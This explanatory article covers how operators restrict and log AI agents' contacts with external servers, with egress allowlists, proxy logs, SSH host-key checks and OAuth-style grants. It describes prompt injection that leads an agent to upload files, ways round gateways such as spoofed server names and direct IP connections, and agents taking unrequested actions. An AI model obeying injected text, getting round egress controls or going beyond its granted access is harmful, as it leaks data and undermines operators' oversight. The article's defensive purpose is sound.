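# Controlling and logging AI agents' access to external servers

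## What happens when an agent contacts a new server

An AI agent is a program in which an AI model chooses and carries out actions through tools, with little or no step-by-step human direction. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) uses the programmer Simon Willison's shorter definition, that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". Companies use agents to write software, process data and maintain computers. Much of this work requires a software package, a database or something else on an external server, and the person who set the task often has not named that server. Controlling and logging an agent's access to external servers means deciding which servers it may reach, who gives permission, and what evidence remains afterwards.

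Firewalls, access rules and audit logs long predate AI agents. They were mostly designed for programs whose authors fixed the destinations in advance, or for people who could later answer for what they typed. An agent chooses which servers to contact as it works, and the organisation that runs it, the operator, has to answer for those choices.

The model only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, passes the model's requests to tools, returns the results to the model and usually writes the log. Agents often work on a remote host, which is a machine reached over a network, such as one the operator rents from a cloud company. An external server is a machine or service outside the operator's control, and its owner is whoever controls it. A first contact is the agent's first attempt to reach a given external server within a stated task or period.

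In a hypothetical case, a freight company runs an agent on a newly rented host to update a reporting tool, which compiles shipment figures every night and sends them to the company's customs broker. The new version needs a charting package from a server that nobody at the company has used. After installing the package, the agent must log in to the broker's machine and update the part of the tool that runs there. The company has an account on that machine, with a key that the broker's administrator accepted two years ago for nightly file deliveries. The agent was told to "update the reporting tool and check that tonight's report arrives", with no mention of any server.

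### From a line of text to a change on another machine

Contact with the package server begins when the model, given the task and a list of tools, writes a structured text request to run a download command. The model "never runs anything on its own", as Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains; other code performs the operation and returns the result. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the same cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, where a single turn can include hundreds of these requests. The model can decline to make the request, and its written instructions may tell it to decline. But as Pirch and colleagues point out, those instructions act only through the model, so later text in the same conversation can override them.

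The harness can refuse the command outright, test it against fixed rules, or hold it until a person or another model approves. *CARE* (2026) describes a checker that puts each shell command into a standard form without running it, looks for dangerous patterns, and returns allow, warn or deny. Only unclear cases go to a second model.

How often an agent can act alone depends on its settings. *AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) lists 599 outcomes that a coding agent might bring about, such as deleting a file outside its workspace, and identifies the smallest group of participants able to achieve each one. In the two Codex modes that include approval, 279 of the 597 achievable outcomes needed a second participant, either the user or a reviewing model. In Full Access mode, the agent could bring about all 599 alone.

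The harness is also the natural place to keep a log, since both the command and the conversation that led to it pass through it. But its coverage is incomplete. Bolin notes that Codex's sandbox, which limits what a command can touch, covers only the shell tool that Codex supplies, and that tools from other suppliers must enforce their own limits. Some tools don't run on the operator's side. Anthropic runs web search and web fetch on its own servers, and one request can trigger several searches before any reply comes back. If the freight company's agent reads about the package with web fetch and then downloads it with a shell command, the two requests reach outside servers from different networks. Only the download passes through a firewall around the rented host, so for the web fetch the company relies on Anthropic's account of what ran.

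Suppose the harness lets the download command run on the rented host. The command contains a server's name, but computers connect to numeric addresses, so the host first sends the name to a resolver, a Domain Name System (DNS) server that looks up the address. According to the *Secure Domain Name System (DNS) Deployment Guide* (2026) from NIST, the US standards agency, communication normally cannot begin until this lookup finishes. The resolver is therefore a convenient place to log the attempt and block it, usually by replying that the name does not exist.

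Whoever runs the resolver ends up with a nearly complete list of the names a machine has looked up. *DNS Privacy Considerations* (Wicinski, 2021) treats this as a privacy problem, but the list is also useful evidence for an investigator. However, a lookup doesn't prove that a connection followed, and some connections involve no lookup because the program has cached the address or connects directly to a numeric one. NIST adds that a filter placed far from the client, near the internet, may be unable to identify which client asked. If twenty agents share one resolver, an investigator may then be unable to trace a lookup to a particular agent.

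The host then opens a connection to the address. A gateway, a component that traffic must pass through, can block the connection, and so can the cloud company's network. Engineers call rules on outgoing traffic egress control when something outside the agent enforces them. The strictest form is an allowlist, which permits only the destinations on it. A gateway can record the time, the address and the amount of data, but encryption normally hides the request itself unless the operator has set up the gateway to decrypt traffic.

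The client next checks the server's identity. For an ordinary secure web download, the server presents a certificate, issued by an authority the client already trusts, that ties the server's name to a cryptographic key. If the name and key do not match, the client should stop. A match shows that the host has reached the holder of that name, but not that the agent chose the right name or that the package is safe to install.

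The request now travels to the package server. The server's owner could require a password or an access token, but this server gives the file to anyone. If the owner keeps an access log, it will show the rented host's address, which can be traced to a cloud company but doesn't reveal any connection to freight or agents. The download changes little on the package server, perhaps only a download counter, but it puts new code on the rented host. That code's installation script may contact other servers that don't appear in any of the model's requests.

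### Logging in to someone else's machine

In the second half of the task, the agent logs in to the broker's machine by SSH (Secure Shell), the standard protocol for running commands remotely, and its commands then run on that machine. The freight company's gateway carries them inside one long encrypted connection, so it can't record whether the agent listed a directory or deleted its contents. The harness log will show this, as will the broker's machine if the broker keeps such records. If a command there opens a connection to another server, that traffic leaves through the broker's network, where the freight company's egress rules don't apply.

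The operator can still check commands before they leave. *A Deterministic Security Runtime for LLM Agents on MPI and Batch-Scheduled HPC* (2026) describes a system that does this for agents on large computing clusters, many of which accept outside users only through SSH. The system applies the same checks to remote commands as to local ones. It refuses any remote script given by a relative path (one that starts from the current directory), because the checker cannot determine which directory the session will start in. It accepts a script only from a declared directory that it has a local copy of. These checks depend on what the operator knows about the remote machine, and the operator may know very little about the broker's machine.

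### Trust on first use

In SSH, the user's key proves to the server who is logging in, and the server's host key proves to the user's program that it has reached the right machine. The second check works only if the program can verify that the host key belongs to that server. The SSH standard, *The Secure Shell (SSH) Protocol Architecture* (Ylonen and Lonvick, 2006), describes two ways to do this: the program can check the key against a local list of servers and their keys, or a central authority can certify it.

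A client often has no way to check the key of a server it hasn't contacted before. The standard therefore lets a program accept the key unchecked the first time, save it, and compare against it on every later visit, a practice called trust on first use. Ylonen and Lonvick advise against allowing this by default, but they also argue that a stricter protocol would do no good if people declined to use it. An unchecked first connection still protects against someone who only listens to the traffic, but not against someone who sits between the client and the server, poses as the server and passes messages along.

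OpenSSH, the widely used SSH program, has a setting that controls whether it accepts a new server's key, according to the copy of its manual published by Arch Linux. By default, the program asks the user to confirm an unknown key. Under "accept-new", it saves the key without asking and refuses to connect only if a known server's key later changes. Under "yes", somebody must add every new key by hand. The default is designed for a person at the keyboard. In an unattended run, either the agent gets the question and can answer yes itself, or nobody gets it and the login fails. An operator in a hurry may choose "accept-new" to avoid the question.

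People rarely seem to verify server keys. Gutmann (2011), in *Do Users Verify SSH Keys?*, asked support staff at two organisations with several thousand computer-literate users how many had called or emailed to verify a changed server key in the past several years. The staff could not recall or find a single case. This is weaker evidence than an experiment, and it would miss anyone who checked the key against a published list without contacting support, but it is consistent with other reports. Kayali, Schmitt and Roesner (2025) write that even knowledgeable users fail to verify fingerprints, the short codes that stand for keys. Ylonen (2019), in *SSH Key Management Challenges and Requirements*, found that most of the dozens of large enterprises he had worked with had no system for managing host keys. One had 30,000 machines sharing the same key, so a correct match there could not distinguish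 one machine from another.

An agent could compare a forty-character fingerprint more reliably than a person, but it has nothing to compare it with. The company's old host may have held the broker's key for two years, while the new host starts with an empty list of known keys. Unless someone copies the key across or gets the fingerprint from the broker by telephone, the first login proves only that some machine at the broker's address offered a key. Each later match proves only that the same key is still in use. If the first machine was an impostor, the log will still show an unbroken run of successful checks.

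### Authorised, recorded, proved

Discussions of agent access often conflate three questions that can have different answers: whether the contact was authorised, whether it was recorded, and whether the record can prove to a sceptic what happened.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes authorisation from authentication, which only establishes who is asking. It also stresses that an agent may be able to reach a service without having permission to use it. When the broker's machine accepts the company's key, it has authenticated the company, but this does not establish whether the company may change software there.

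An agent's contact with a server can go unrecorded even if it is harmless and permitted. For example, the harness log may contain the line "install charting package" but not list the three servers that the installation script then contacted.

Proof is harder because it depends on who wrote the record. If the broker finds a damaged file and the freight company produces a harness log showing that its agent never touched it, the broker has only the company's word that the log is genuine and complete. In the threat model of *VET Your Agent* (2025), the main adversary is the agent's host, which may fabricate outputs, suppress them, or disclose only the flattering ones. Most operators are not adversaries of this kind, but an honest operator still has the same trouble convincing an outsider. A record from a second writer, outside the agent and its harness, would help that operator as much as it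 would help the broker.

### Whose permission

"Authorised" can also mean permission from either of two parties. The operator decides where its agent may go, and the server's owner decides who may connect and what they may do there. The package server's owner lets everyone in, but the freight company has never considered whether its agent should fetch code from there. The company clearly wants the agent to log in to the broker's machine, but the broker agreed to accept file deliveries and has heard nothing about software updates, or about an AI agent making them.

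The SSH standard allows a server's policy to limit what each user may do, so the broker could have restricted the key to file transfers. The administrator in the example never did, and such neglect is common. Ylonen reports that in several large financial institutions, about 90% of the keys authorised to log in were unused. Those keys stayed valid after people left or no longer needed access, and about 10% of all authorised keys gave administrator rights. A working key is therefore weak evidence that the owner still agrees to the access, let alone to a new use of it.

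The law is also unsettled. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity over an assistant that entered Amazon customers' accounts with the customers' consent. In March 2026 a US district court granted an injunction because Amazon itself had not authorised the access, according to *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cooley. An appeals court vacated the injunction on August 4, holding that the agent was a tool and that the user, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's servers. Another law firm, Ballard Spahr (2026), reports that the court relied partly on the fact that the assistant sent screen information through the user's own device. An agent on a rented host may not send anything through a user's device, so it is far from clear that the court's reasoning applies to it.

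Five views compete over who or what should decide on a first contact, and what should count as proof of it:

- A network boundary outside the agent should stop connections the operator has not approved and record the rest, a principle behind runtimes that enclose an existing agent, such as Nvidia's NemoClaw, and behind NIST's advice on filtering name lookups.
- Each access should rest on a grant, a permission that names who may do what and that others can verify, as Surapani and colleagues argue and as *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) proposes in a design that refuses any request not signed with the agent's own key.
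- A person or a second model should review a new contact before it happens, which is the approach OpenAI builds into Codex's approval modes and *CARE* reserves for unclear commands.
- The server's owner should have the final say over who comes in, whatever the operator or user has allowed, as Amazon argued against Perplexity.
- Proof should come from records that neither the agent nor its harness can rewrite, a position close to that of *VET Your Agent*, which wants outsiders to be able to check an agent's output without trusting the host that ran it.

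## The case for blocking every server not on a list

A network rule enforced outside the agent works no matter what the model does. Suppose the web page describing the charting package contains hidden instructions to upload the freight company's customer files to a stranger's server. This kind of attack, called prompt injection, can succeed because the model receives both the page and the user's request as text. Under a policy called default deny, a gateway blocks every destination that isn't on its list, so the upload fails even if the model follows the instructions. Anthropic gives the same reason for isolating its coding agent, Claude Code, from the network, saying that an agent acting on injected text can't leak data to a server it can't reach or download malware from one.

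The rule also helps when nobody is attacking. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) describes a benchmark of 500 scenarios that measured how often agents take harmless but unrequested actions. Claude Code's rate rose from 0.0% to 17.1% when the sentence stating what the task authorised was removed. A firewall rule stays the same however the prompt is worded. It also covers programs that the model never mentioned, such as a package's installation script.

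A list of permitted servers has an advantage over a list of forbidden ones because its author doesn't have to predict every bad destination. Rashidi reports a test of 1,709 lists of forbidden commands collected from GitHub. Between 69.0% and 98.6% of them were fragile, depending on the type of bypass. Those lists named commands, so the figures don't apply directly to servers, but forbidding servers by name looks even less promising because anyone can register a new name in minutes.

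The gateway needs protection from the agent. Anthropic points out that an agent that can change files anywhere on its machine could use them to regain network access, so network isolation also depends on limiting which files the agent can change.

### How OpenShell handles a connection

OpenShell is the sandbox software that NemoClaw builds on. According to NVIDIA's *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance*, an agent in a Docker container has no network connection of its own. Instead, it has a private channel to a supervisor, a separate process whose proxy makes connections for the agent. A program that ignores its proxy settings therefore has no other route to external servers.

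For each connection, the supervisor gives a policy engine the destination host, the port and the program making the request. The engine looks for an entry that matches all three, and if there is none, the proxy refuses. The freight company could allow the charting download with a short policy, adapted here from NVIDIA's *Write Your First Sandbox Network Policy*:

```yaml
network_policies:
  charting_package:
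    endpoints:
      - host: charts.example.com
        port: 443
        protocol: rest
        enforcement: enforce
        access: read-only
    binaries:
      - path: /usr/bin/curl
```

The policy lets curl, a common download program, connect to one host on the usual port for secure web traffic. The `protocol` line makes the proxy check each web request against the rules that follow. "Read-only" permits the methods GET, HEAD and OPTIONS, which ask for information and aren't supposed to change anything. "Enforce" blocks all other requests.

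When the agent runs curl, the proxy finds the matching entry and looks up the host's address itself. It rejects certain internal addresses, including the one where cloud companies hand out a machine's credentials. It then decrypts the request, finds a GET, and forwards it. In the format that NVIDIA's *Sandbox Logging* sets out, the log would gain two lines:

```
NET:OPEN [INFO] ALLOWED /usr/bin/curl(58) -> charts.example.com:443 [policy:charting_package engine:opa]
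HTTP:GET [INFO] ALLOWED GET https://charts.example.com/charts-2.1.tar.gz [policy:charting_package engine:opa]
```

Next the installation script runs under Python and tries to send usage statistics to a server that the company has never heard of. No entry matches, so the script gets an error and the log gets this:

```
NET:OPEN [MED] DENIED /usr/bin/python3(64) -> stats.example.net:443 [policy:- engine:opa] [reason:no matching policy]
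```

Nobody had to read the script to stop it. If curl had tried to upload something to charts.example.com instead, the connection would have opened, but the proxy would have refused the request and logged its method and path.

OpenShell's check on the calling program has two weaknesses. OpenShell fingerprints each permitted program when it first observes it and refuses connections if the file later changes. This is again trust on first use, so it detects a replaced program but not one that was bad from the start. An entry can also match any program that launched the one making the connection. NVIDIA suggests naming the agent's own program when a rule is meant for the agent, but the rule then also covers everything the agent starts, including installation scripts.

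The `enforcement` line is easy to overlook, and if a policy omits it, NVIDIA's default is "audit", under which the proxy logs a forbidden request and forwards it anyway. Unlisted servers stay blocked, but write requests to listed servers go through despite the read-only limit. The full example in NVIDIA's *Policy Schema Reference* sets "enforce" for GitHub but omits the line for npm, the main registry of JavaScript packages. Under the documented default, an agent with the right credentials could publish a package to npm, and the proxy would only log the violation.

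The log has limits too. NVIDIA's *OCSF JSON Export* describes collection as best-effort and doesn't guarantee a complete history, although the tutorial says "Nothing gets out silently". Log lines wait in a queue of 1,024, and when it fills up, the software drops new lines to avoid delaying enforcement. The supervisor stores its log files where the agent's programs can't read them, but it keeps only three daily files of each kind, and under Docker they are held in temporary memory. Operators who need a longer history have to copy the logs elsewhere. A full record includes the time, destination, program and decision, but not the task or the person who approved the rule.

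The policy is much less useful for the second half of the freight company's task. An entry could let the SSH program reach the broker's machine, but OpenShell relays traffic other than web requests without inspecting it, so the log would record only that a session opened.

### What a gateway can see

OpenShell decrypts web traffic by default. Many gateways don't, and what they can rule on depends on where they look.

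| What the gateway checks | What it can rule on | What it misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numeric address | Address and port | Which of several sites at a shared address the agent wants | Addresses change, so the list goes stale |
| Name lookup | The name requested | Connections made directly to an address | The resolver accumulates a history of names |
| Announced server name | The name the client gives when it opens an encrypted connection | The page, the method and the content | Sites break when they depend on unlisted hosts |
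| Decrypted request | Method, path and, if needed, content | Encrypted traffic that the operator has exempted | The gateway can read passwords and personal data |

*Control which domains your AI agents can access*, from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, describes a design based on the third row. The agent's browser runs in a private network with no public address, and its traffic passes through a firewall. Before encryption starts, a client normally sends the name of the server it wants in a field called Server Name Indication. The firewall checks this name against the allowlist and drops the connection if the name isn't on it. Because the client sends the name only after making initial contact with the server, the firewall has to let that first exchange through, and a blocked server's logs may still show a brief connection.

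A firewall that filters by server name leaves the content private and takes fairly few resources to run. But it relies on the client to give the true name, and AWS warns that traffic with manipulated headers could bypass the filter. AWS also recommends filtering name lookups, because an agent might otherwise look up a blocked server and connect to its address directly. Claude Code's local proxy has a similar limit because it filters by the requested hostname and doesn't decrypt traffic, according to Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*.

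Rules based on IP addresses can back up a domain name filter, but the address behind a name can change. OpenAI supplies a sample firewall for Codex, and OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* tells operators who rely on domain lists to refresh the addresses behind each name and guard against names that suddenly point somewhere new. Codex's own check before each connection reduces the risk of such a sudden change but doesn't eliminate it.

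Only decryption lets the operator distinguish reading from writing on the same host, which matters for a site like GitHub. It can also keep secrets away from the agent. Under OpenShell, the agent holds a placeholder, and the proxy substitutes the real key on the way out. However, every password and customer record then passes through the proxy in readable form. Clients must also trust the gateway's certificates. If a server requires the client's certificate, NVIDIA advises exempting it from decryption, and the proxy then relays data it can't read.

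Request rules also take more work to maintain. Some services put the operation in the body of a request, so a rule based on GET and POST can't separate searches from deletions. GraphQL is a common interface that works this way, and OpenShell has a separate rule type for it. GET is also only a rough guide to safety, because the address of a request can contain data.

For the charting package, checking the server's name is probably enough, because the company wants one file from one place. Decrypting traffic is worthwhile for services where the agent logs in and can change things.

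### Building the list, and why it grows

Few operators know in advance which servers their software contacts. The procedure in NVIDIA's *Customize Sandbox Policies* is to start with a small policy, watch the log for refusals, add the missing entries and repeat. OpenShell applies new network rules without a restart. Even a simple job may take several rounds. For example, installing a Python package from the standard index requires access to both pypi.org and files.pythonhosted.org, which hosts the files. If a program stops at the first refusal, the log won't show what it would have contacted next.

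The operator can instead let traffic through for a while and build the list from the record. Docker, which makes widely used container software, provides a suitable log for its agent sandboxes. A sample from Docker shows 15 requests to Anthropic's model service, 8 to the npm registry and 2 to a GitHub file server, with the matching rule and the time of the last request for each server. Building the list this way is quicker, but the log records what the agent contacted, which may differ from what it needed. If the charting package's script sends its statistics during the trial, the statistics server ends up on the list, while a server that the company needs once a quarter will probably be missing.

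The list tends to grow however it starts, because a missing entry breaks someone's work immediately, while an unnecessary one causes no error. Web pages add to this growth because they can depend on other servers. AWS notes that its documentation site loads material from cloudfront.net, a content delivery network, so a user who allows the site may also have to allow the network for pages to display properly. Many unrelated customers publish through that network.

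Exceptions also tend to stay in place after the task that prompted them ends. In OpenShell, a server approved during a run stays approved until someone destroys the sandbox. In Claude Code, a developer can add domains to the organisation's list unless an administrator has turned on a setting that ignores such additions. Docker's log could help people remove unused rules, since it shows when an agent last used each one, but someone has to check it.

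Ready-made lists save this work but tend to be broad. The "common dependencies" list in OpenAI's *Agent internet access* has 71 domains. Most belong to software projects and package registries, but the list also includes google.com, microsoft.com and azure.com. OpenAI promises to update the list as tools change, so an operator who uses it also accepts OpenAI's future changes.

### What coding agents ship with

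The makers of the main coding agents have all adopted some form of default deny, with different starting points and different exceptions.

| Product | Default network access for commands | Main exception |
|---|---|---|
| Codex, local | Off; Codex asks before running a command that needs it | Web search works, using OpenAI's stored index |
| Codex, cloud | Off once setup ends | Setup scripts have full internet access |
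| Claude Code, local | The user must switch the sandbox on; it then starts with no permitted domains and asks about each new one | The sandbox covers shell commands, not every built-in tool |
| Claude Code, cloud | Package registries and other domains on Anthropic's list | GitHub, connectors and hosts with stored keys bypass the list |
| GitHub Copilot coding agent, as of July 2025 | GitHub's recommended list | Users can disable the firewall |

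Local Codex is the strictest of these by default, but turning on network access and restricting it are separate settings, according to OpenAI, so a user who changes only the first gives commands unrestricted access. Local Claude Code has a comparable weakness. If its sandbox can't start, for example, because a component is missing, it shows a warning and runs commands without one. Anthropic provides a setting that makes it fail instead, which an operator running agents unattended would surely want.

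In cloud sessions of Claude Code, much of the traffic bypasses the allowlist. Connectors, which link Claude to services such as a company's document store, send their traffic through Anthropic's servers. According to Anthropic, storing a key for a service also generally opens access to that service's host, even if the network setting would otherwise block it. An operator who reads only the list of allowed domains would therefore not see every server the agent can reach. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* sensibly recommends setting network rules according to where each tool connects from.

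The others could usefully copy the way Copilot reports blocked requests. When the firewall blocks a request, the agent adds a warning to the pull request, the page where a developer reviews the proposed change (GitHub, 2025). The developer therefore sees the warning while reviewing the work, even if nobody opens the log.

Strict defaults can also stop an agent from working. According to NVIDIA's *Default Policy Reference* page, OpenShell's default policy fully covers Claude Code but does not cover Codex, so if a user starts Codex in OpenShell without writing a policy, the proxy blocks Codex's calls to OpenAI's model.

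### Listed services with a longer reach

An allowlist limits which servers the agent contacts directly, but not what those servers do next, including any connections that the agent's commands open from the broker's machine. On large platforms, one allowed domain can also cover content from millions of strangers. Docker's *Policies* warns that allowing github.com admits everything on it, including whatever users have uploaded. The sample list in AWS's guide includes all of amazonaws.com, and the guide cautions that this covers public storage and other endpoints that customers host on AWS. Someone could rent space there to receive stolen files.

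A gateway built for a particular service can narrow the access that a list entry grants. Anthropic sends GitHub traffic from its hosted cloud sessions through a dedicated proxy, which allows API requests only for the repositories attached to the session and blocks branch deletion. It doesn't restrict which branches the agent may update. It also rejects all requests to GitHub's GraphQL API, so some standard GitHub commands fail. Such a proxy gives tighter control than an entry for "github.com", but each service needs its own, which someone has to build and maintain. Most operators will do this for one or two services at most and accept broad entries for the rest.

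### Research that needs the open web

Default deny suits the freight company, whose agent needs a handful of servers, much better than it suits open-ended research. In a network guide for an app that searches scientific literature, Anthropic tells customers to expect some full-text downloads to fail on networks that allow only listed hosts, because the free copy of an article may be on any server. The operator can't list those hosts in advance, and permitting every domain would remove the restriction.

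Codex's stored search index lets the agent search widely while its commands stay offline. It also reduces the agent's exposure to arbitrary live content, though OpenAI still tells users to treat the results as untrusted. The pages may be out of date, and the operator depends on OpenAI to decide what the index contains.

Another option is to split the job between two agents. One reads the open web but holds no secrets, and the other works with the company's files and can reach only the servers on a short list. Injected text could still reach the second agent through the first one's reports, and the remedy would be to restrict the form of those reports. Rashidi describes a design with two firewalls. One converts messages from other agents into a fixed, structured format to strip out manipulative content, and the other limits outgoing information to the level of detail that the task needs. Across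 hundreds of simulated attacks, the design substantially cut the attackers' success rate while the agents still did their tasks.

That is the only paper on network egress control in Rashidi's July 2026 review of 39 papers on execution security, most of them about agents. Rashidi assigns each paper to a single category, so the count slightly understates interest in the subject. A sandbox that filters a browser agent's web requests, for example, appears under isolation. The egress paper mainly concerns the content of messages. It doesn't test the ordinary arrangement these companies recommend, a list of permitted servers, over months of real work. Nobody in the review measures how often such a list stops harm, how often it blocks legitimate work, or how quickly it grows.

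The argument for default deny therefore rests mostly on its logic and on the makers' own descriptions of their products. The logic is strong for unlisted servers, because the agent can't reach them if the gateway works and there is no other route. It gives less assurance that the list itself is right. Rashidi finds that every enforcement mechanism in the review assumes an honest policy author and does not address mistakes in writing the policy. Those mistakes may well be the main risk for an allowlist, and they can be as small as a missing "enforce" or an entry that somebody added to get a build working and never removed.

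## The case for requiring a verifiable grant for each access

An allowlist entry for the broker's machine lets the freight company's agent connect to it, but doesn't show whether the broker agreed to a software update, which employee wanted one, or when the permission expires. Surapani and colleagues judge a particular call by whether it falls within what a person delegated for that task at that time.

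On this view, every access should require a grant that the receiving service can verify itself. An authorization server issues the grant, along with an access token that the agent sends with each request. This gives the broker better evidence of authorization than a working key does. If instructions injected through a web page change what the agent tries to do partway through the job, the token still covers only what it covered at the start.

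The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, is discussing a detailed plan along these lines. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) describes an Agent Identity Management System (AIMS). Kasselman and colleagues, who come from OpenAI, AWS, Okta and other companies, deliberately define no new protocol. For permissions they rely on OAuth 2.0, the framework behind the web pages that ask whether one app may use your account in another.

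### Identifier, credential and token

Under AIMS, every agent has exactly one identifier, which looks like a web address and is unique within its organisation's domain. Anyone could copy an identifier, so the agent also needs a credential that ties the identifier to a cryptographic key. The credential must have an expiry time and should be short-lived. Before issuing or renewing one, the system can check what software the agent runs and where. Many services instead give programs static API keys, which are long strings that work as passwords. Kasselman and colleagues call these keys an "antipattern". They don't identify the agent, usually last a long time and are hard to replace.

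The model must never have access to the credentials. Other code attaches them to requests, so injected text can't make the model reveal them. OpenShell's placeholders serve the same purpose.

The credential establishes who the agent is, and the access token sets out what it may do. Suppose the broker offered a web service for updating its customers' reporting tools. Once decoded, a token for the freight company's agent might look like this:

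```json
{
  "iss": "https://auth.broker.example",
  "client_id": "wimse://freight.example/agent/report-updater",
  "sub": "it-manager@freight.example",
  "aud": "https://reports.broker.example",
  "scope": "report-tool:update report:read",
  "iat": 1796464800,
  "exp": 1796465400,
  "jti": "task-4418-01"
}
```

`client_id` identifies the agent, and `sub` identifies the employee it acts for. `aud` (for "audience") identifies the service that should accept the token, and `scope` lists the permitted operations. The two long numbers are the times of issue and expiry, ten minutes apart. The broker's authorization server, named under `iss`, signs the token and gives it an identifier, `jti`, which helps people find it in the logs.

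For each request, the broker's service verifies the token's signature, audience and expiry time, then compares the request with the scope. If the agent tries to delete an archived report, which is outside the scope, the service rejects the request even though the token is genuine. The service can also check each token with the authorization server, which takes an extra request but catches tokens that the server has cancelled before they expire.

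An ordinary token works for anyone who copies it, so AIMS also describes ways for the agent to prove that it holds the matching key. A harder problem is translating the employee's one-sentence request into the scope `report-tool:update`. The AIMS draft does not cover this step. In practice the model may well do it, and if it requests more access than the task needs and the employee approves, the agent gets a valid grant for that excess access.

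### How the agent gets a grant

An employee with an account at the broker could approve the update in a browser. The agent sends the employee to the authorization server's web page, which shows what the agent is asking for. The employee logs in there, so the agent never sees the password. If the employee agrees, the server sends the agent a one-time code. The agent exchanges this code for an access token, using its short-lived credential to prove its identity.

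When the agent checks in the middle of the night that the report has arrived, nobody will be at a browser. For work like this, the agent can request a token on its own behalf, and that token names no employee. *Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026) works out a version of this for companies with many agents. It is an exploratory draft by an Anthropic employee and doesn't represent Anthropic's position. Carleton observes that the person who creates an agent usually can't issue credentials for the services it will use. Companies therefore end up giving all their agents one shared credential, and the service can't distinguish one agent's actions from another's.

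In Carleton's design, the platform that hosts the agents signs a statement about each one, including its groups and roles. An administrator registers the platform's signing service with the broker's authorization server once, and sets which permissions each role gets. From then on, the authorization server must accept agents it has never seen before, with whatever permissions their roles carry. This is convenient, but an agent can have a valid grant on first contact without anyone having considered that particular agent. In effect, whoever can create agents on the platform and assign their roles decides what access they get.

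The freight company may also have its own authorization server, whose tokens mean nothing to the broker. AIMS bridges the two in two steps:

1. The agent exchanges its current token for a signed statement addressed to the broker's authorization server.
2. It presents the statement there and receives a token for the broker's service, if the broker's rules allow it.

The broker keeps control of the second step, but its server has to trust the freight company's server beforehand. A variant reuses the employee's existing login, so the employee does not have to log in again, but both authorization servers must trust the company that handled that login. Okta, which sells login services, based its Cross App Access product on this variant. According to the Japanese technology site @IT, a company sets rules in advance for which connections to allow, and the agent gets a short-lived token for each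 task. The variant suits a large company and its software suppliers better than a freight company and a customs broker, which may have no login provider in common. As of October 2026, agents had no widely adopted protocol for proving their identity across organisations, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *What Amazon's Blocking of Meta’s AI Shopping Agent Reveals*.

*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) concludes that OAuth handles a single delegation well but can't follow one that passes through several agents. If the freight company's agent starts three helpers that all use its credentials, the broker sees only the first agent. A speaker raised this problem at the IETF's July 2026 meeting, according to the IETF's notes.

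An access token usually works for many requests, so it permits more than any one of them needs. AIMS uses transaction tokens to reduce this risk inside the receiving service. When the broker's service gets a request to install version 2.1 of the reporting tool, it can swap the agent's token for one that covers only this installation. The service's internal programs pass the narrower token among themselves. Someone who finds it in a crash report can't use it to install a different file or make a fresh request. But the agent still holds the original token. Transaction tokens also mostly work within one organisation's systems, although the meeting notes mention proposals to extend them.

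### A click in the agent's own window

Under AIMS, clicking yes when local Codex asks to run a command doesn't authorise access to a protected service. Kasselman and colleagues require the agent to back such a confirmation with a grant from the authorization server.

Requiring a verifiable grant for each access makes sense from the broker's side, because the broker can't see the operator click to approve a command, and a faulty harness could report a click that never happened. The click still matters to the operator because it can determine whether the command runs at all. But it records only the operator's permission, and the broker hasn't given any.

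AIMS suggests moving the approval request to a channel the authorization server controls. The server sends a notification to the employee's phone, the employee approves the request there, and the server issues a token. Kasselman and colleagues admit that the existing protocol for this doesn't fit well when the need for approval arises in the middle of a job. Otsuka and colleagues add that it can't keep up with the number of requests autonomous agents make.

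### Where the draft stands

By September 9, 2026, the IETF's WIMSE working group, which deals with the identity of running programs, had adopted the draft by Kasselman and colleagues as draft-ietf-wimse-aims. Adoption means that the group has agreed to work on the text, which is not yet a standard. The July version aimed only for "informational" status, which wouldn't oblige anyone to follow it. Most of those who spoke about adoption in July supported it, although at least two of them had co-written the draft. One participant objected that the draft mixed up its definitions.

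A deeper disagreement is over how much is missing. IDPro's *Assembly Required*, written by one of the draft's authors, argues that the necessary standards already exist and only need to be put together. Otsuka and colleagues think that more engineering alone can't close the gaps. They rated AIMS "partial" in April, partly because its security sections were unfinished, and the July version fills those sections mostly with references to other documents. The first position looks right for one agent dealing with one broker, since the pieces exist and the two companies could set them up. Otsuka and colleagues have the better case on chains of agents and on turning a task into a scope.

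In October 2026, NIST published ten principles for AI agent identity and authorization. Under these principles, an agent's access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. NIST acknowledges that today's standards and technology don't fully meet all ten.

### Grants for remote logins

The broker's machine accepts SSH logins, and AIMS doesn't mention SSH. But AIMS lets an agent exchange its main credential for a second one when an older system can't accept the first, and the second could be a short-lived SSH certificate.

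An ordinary SSH key works until someone removes it. With certificates, the broker's administrator instead tells the machine to trust a certificate authority, which can then sign a fresh key for each task. In OpenSSH, the signing command could look like this:

```
ssh-keygen -s broker_ca -I report-updater-task-4418 -z 4418 \
  -n freight-reports -V +10m \
  -O clear -O force-command=/usr/local/bin/update-report-tool \
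  agent_key.pub
```

The resulting certificate lets the agent log in to the `freight-reports` account for the next ten minutes. The `clear` option removes extra permissions, such as opening an interactive terminal. The label after `-I` and the serial number after `-z` appear in the broker's SSH log when the agent logs in, so anyone reading the log can identify the task. The certificate has no separate field for the employee the agent acts for, so the authority would have to identify the employee in the label.

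Certificates can also solve the first-login problem. A certificate authority can sign the broker's host key, and the freight company can copy the authority's public key to its new host in advance. The agent's machine can then verify the broker's machine on first contact without prompting the agent.

The `force-command` option makes the broker's machine run the named program, no matter what command the agent sends. The program can read the original request and choose among a few permitted actions, such as installing an update or showing the date of the last report. If the freight company runs the certificate authority, the broker should set this limit in its own SSH configuration. Otherwise, the freight company could issue a certificate without it.

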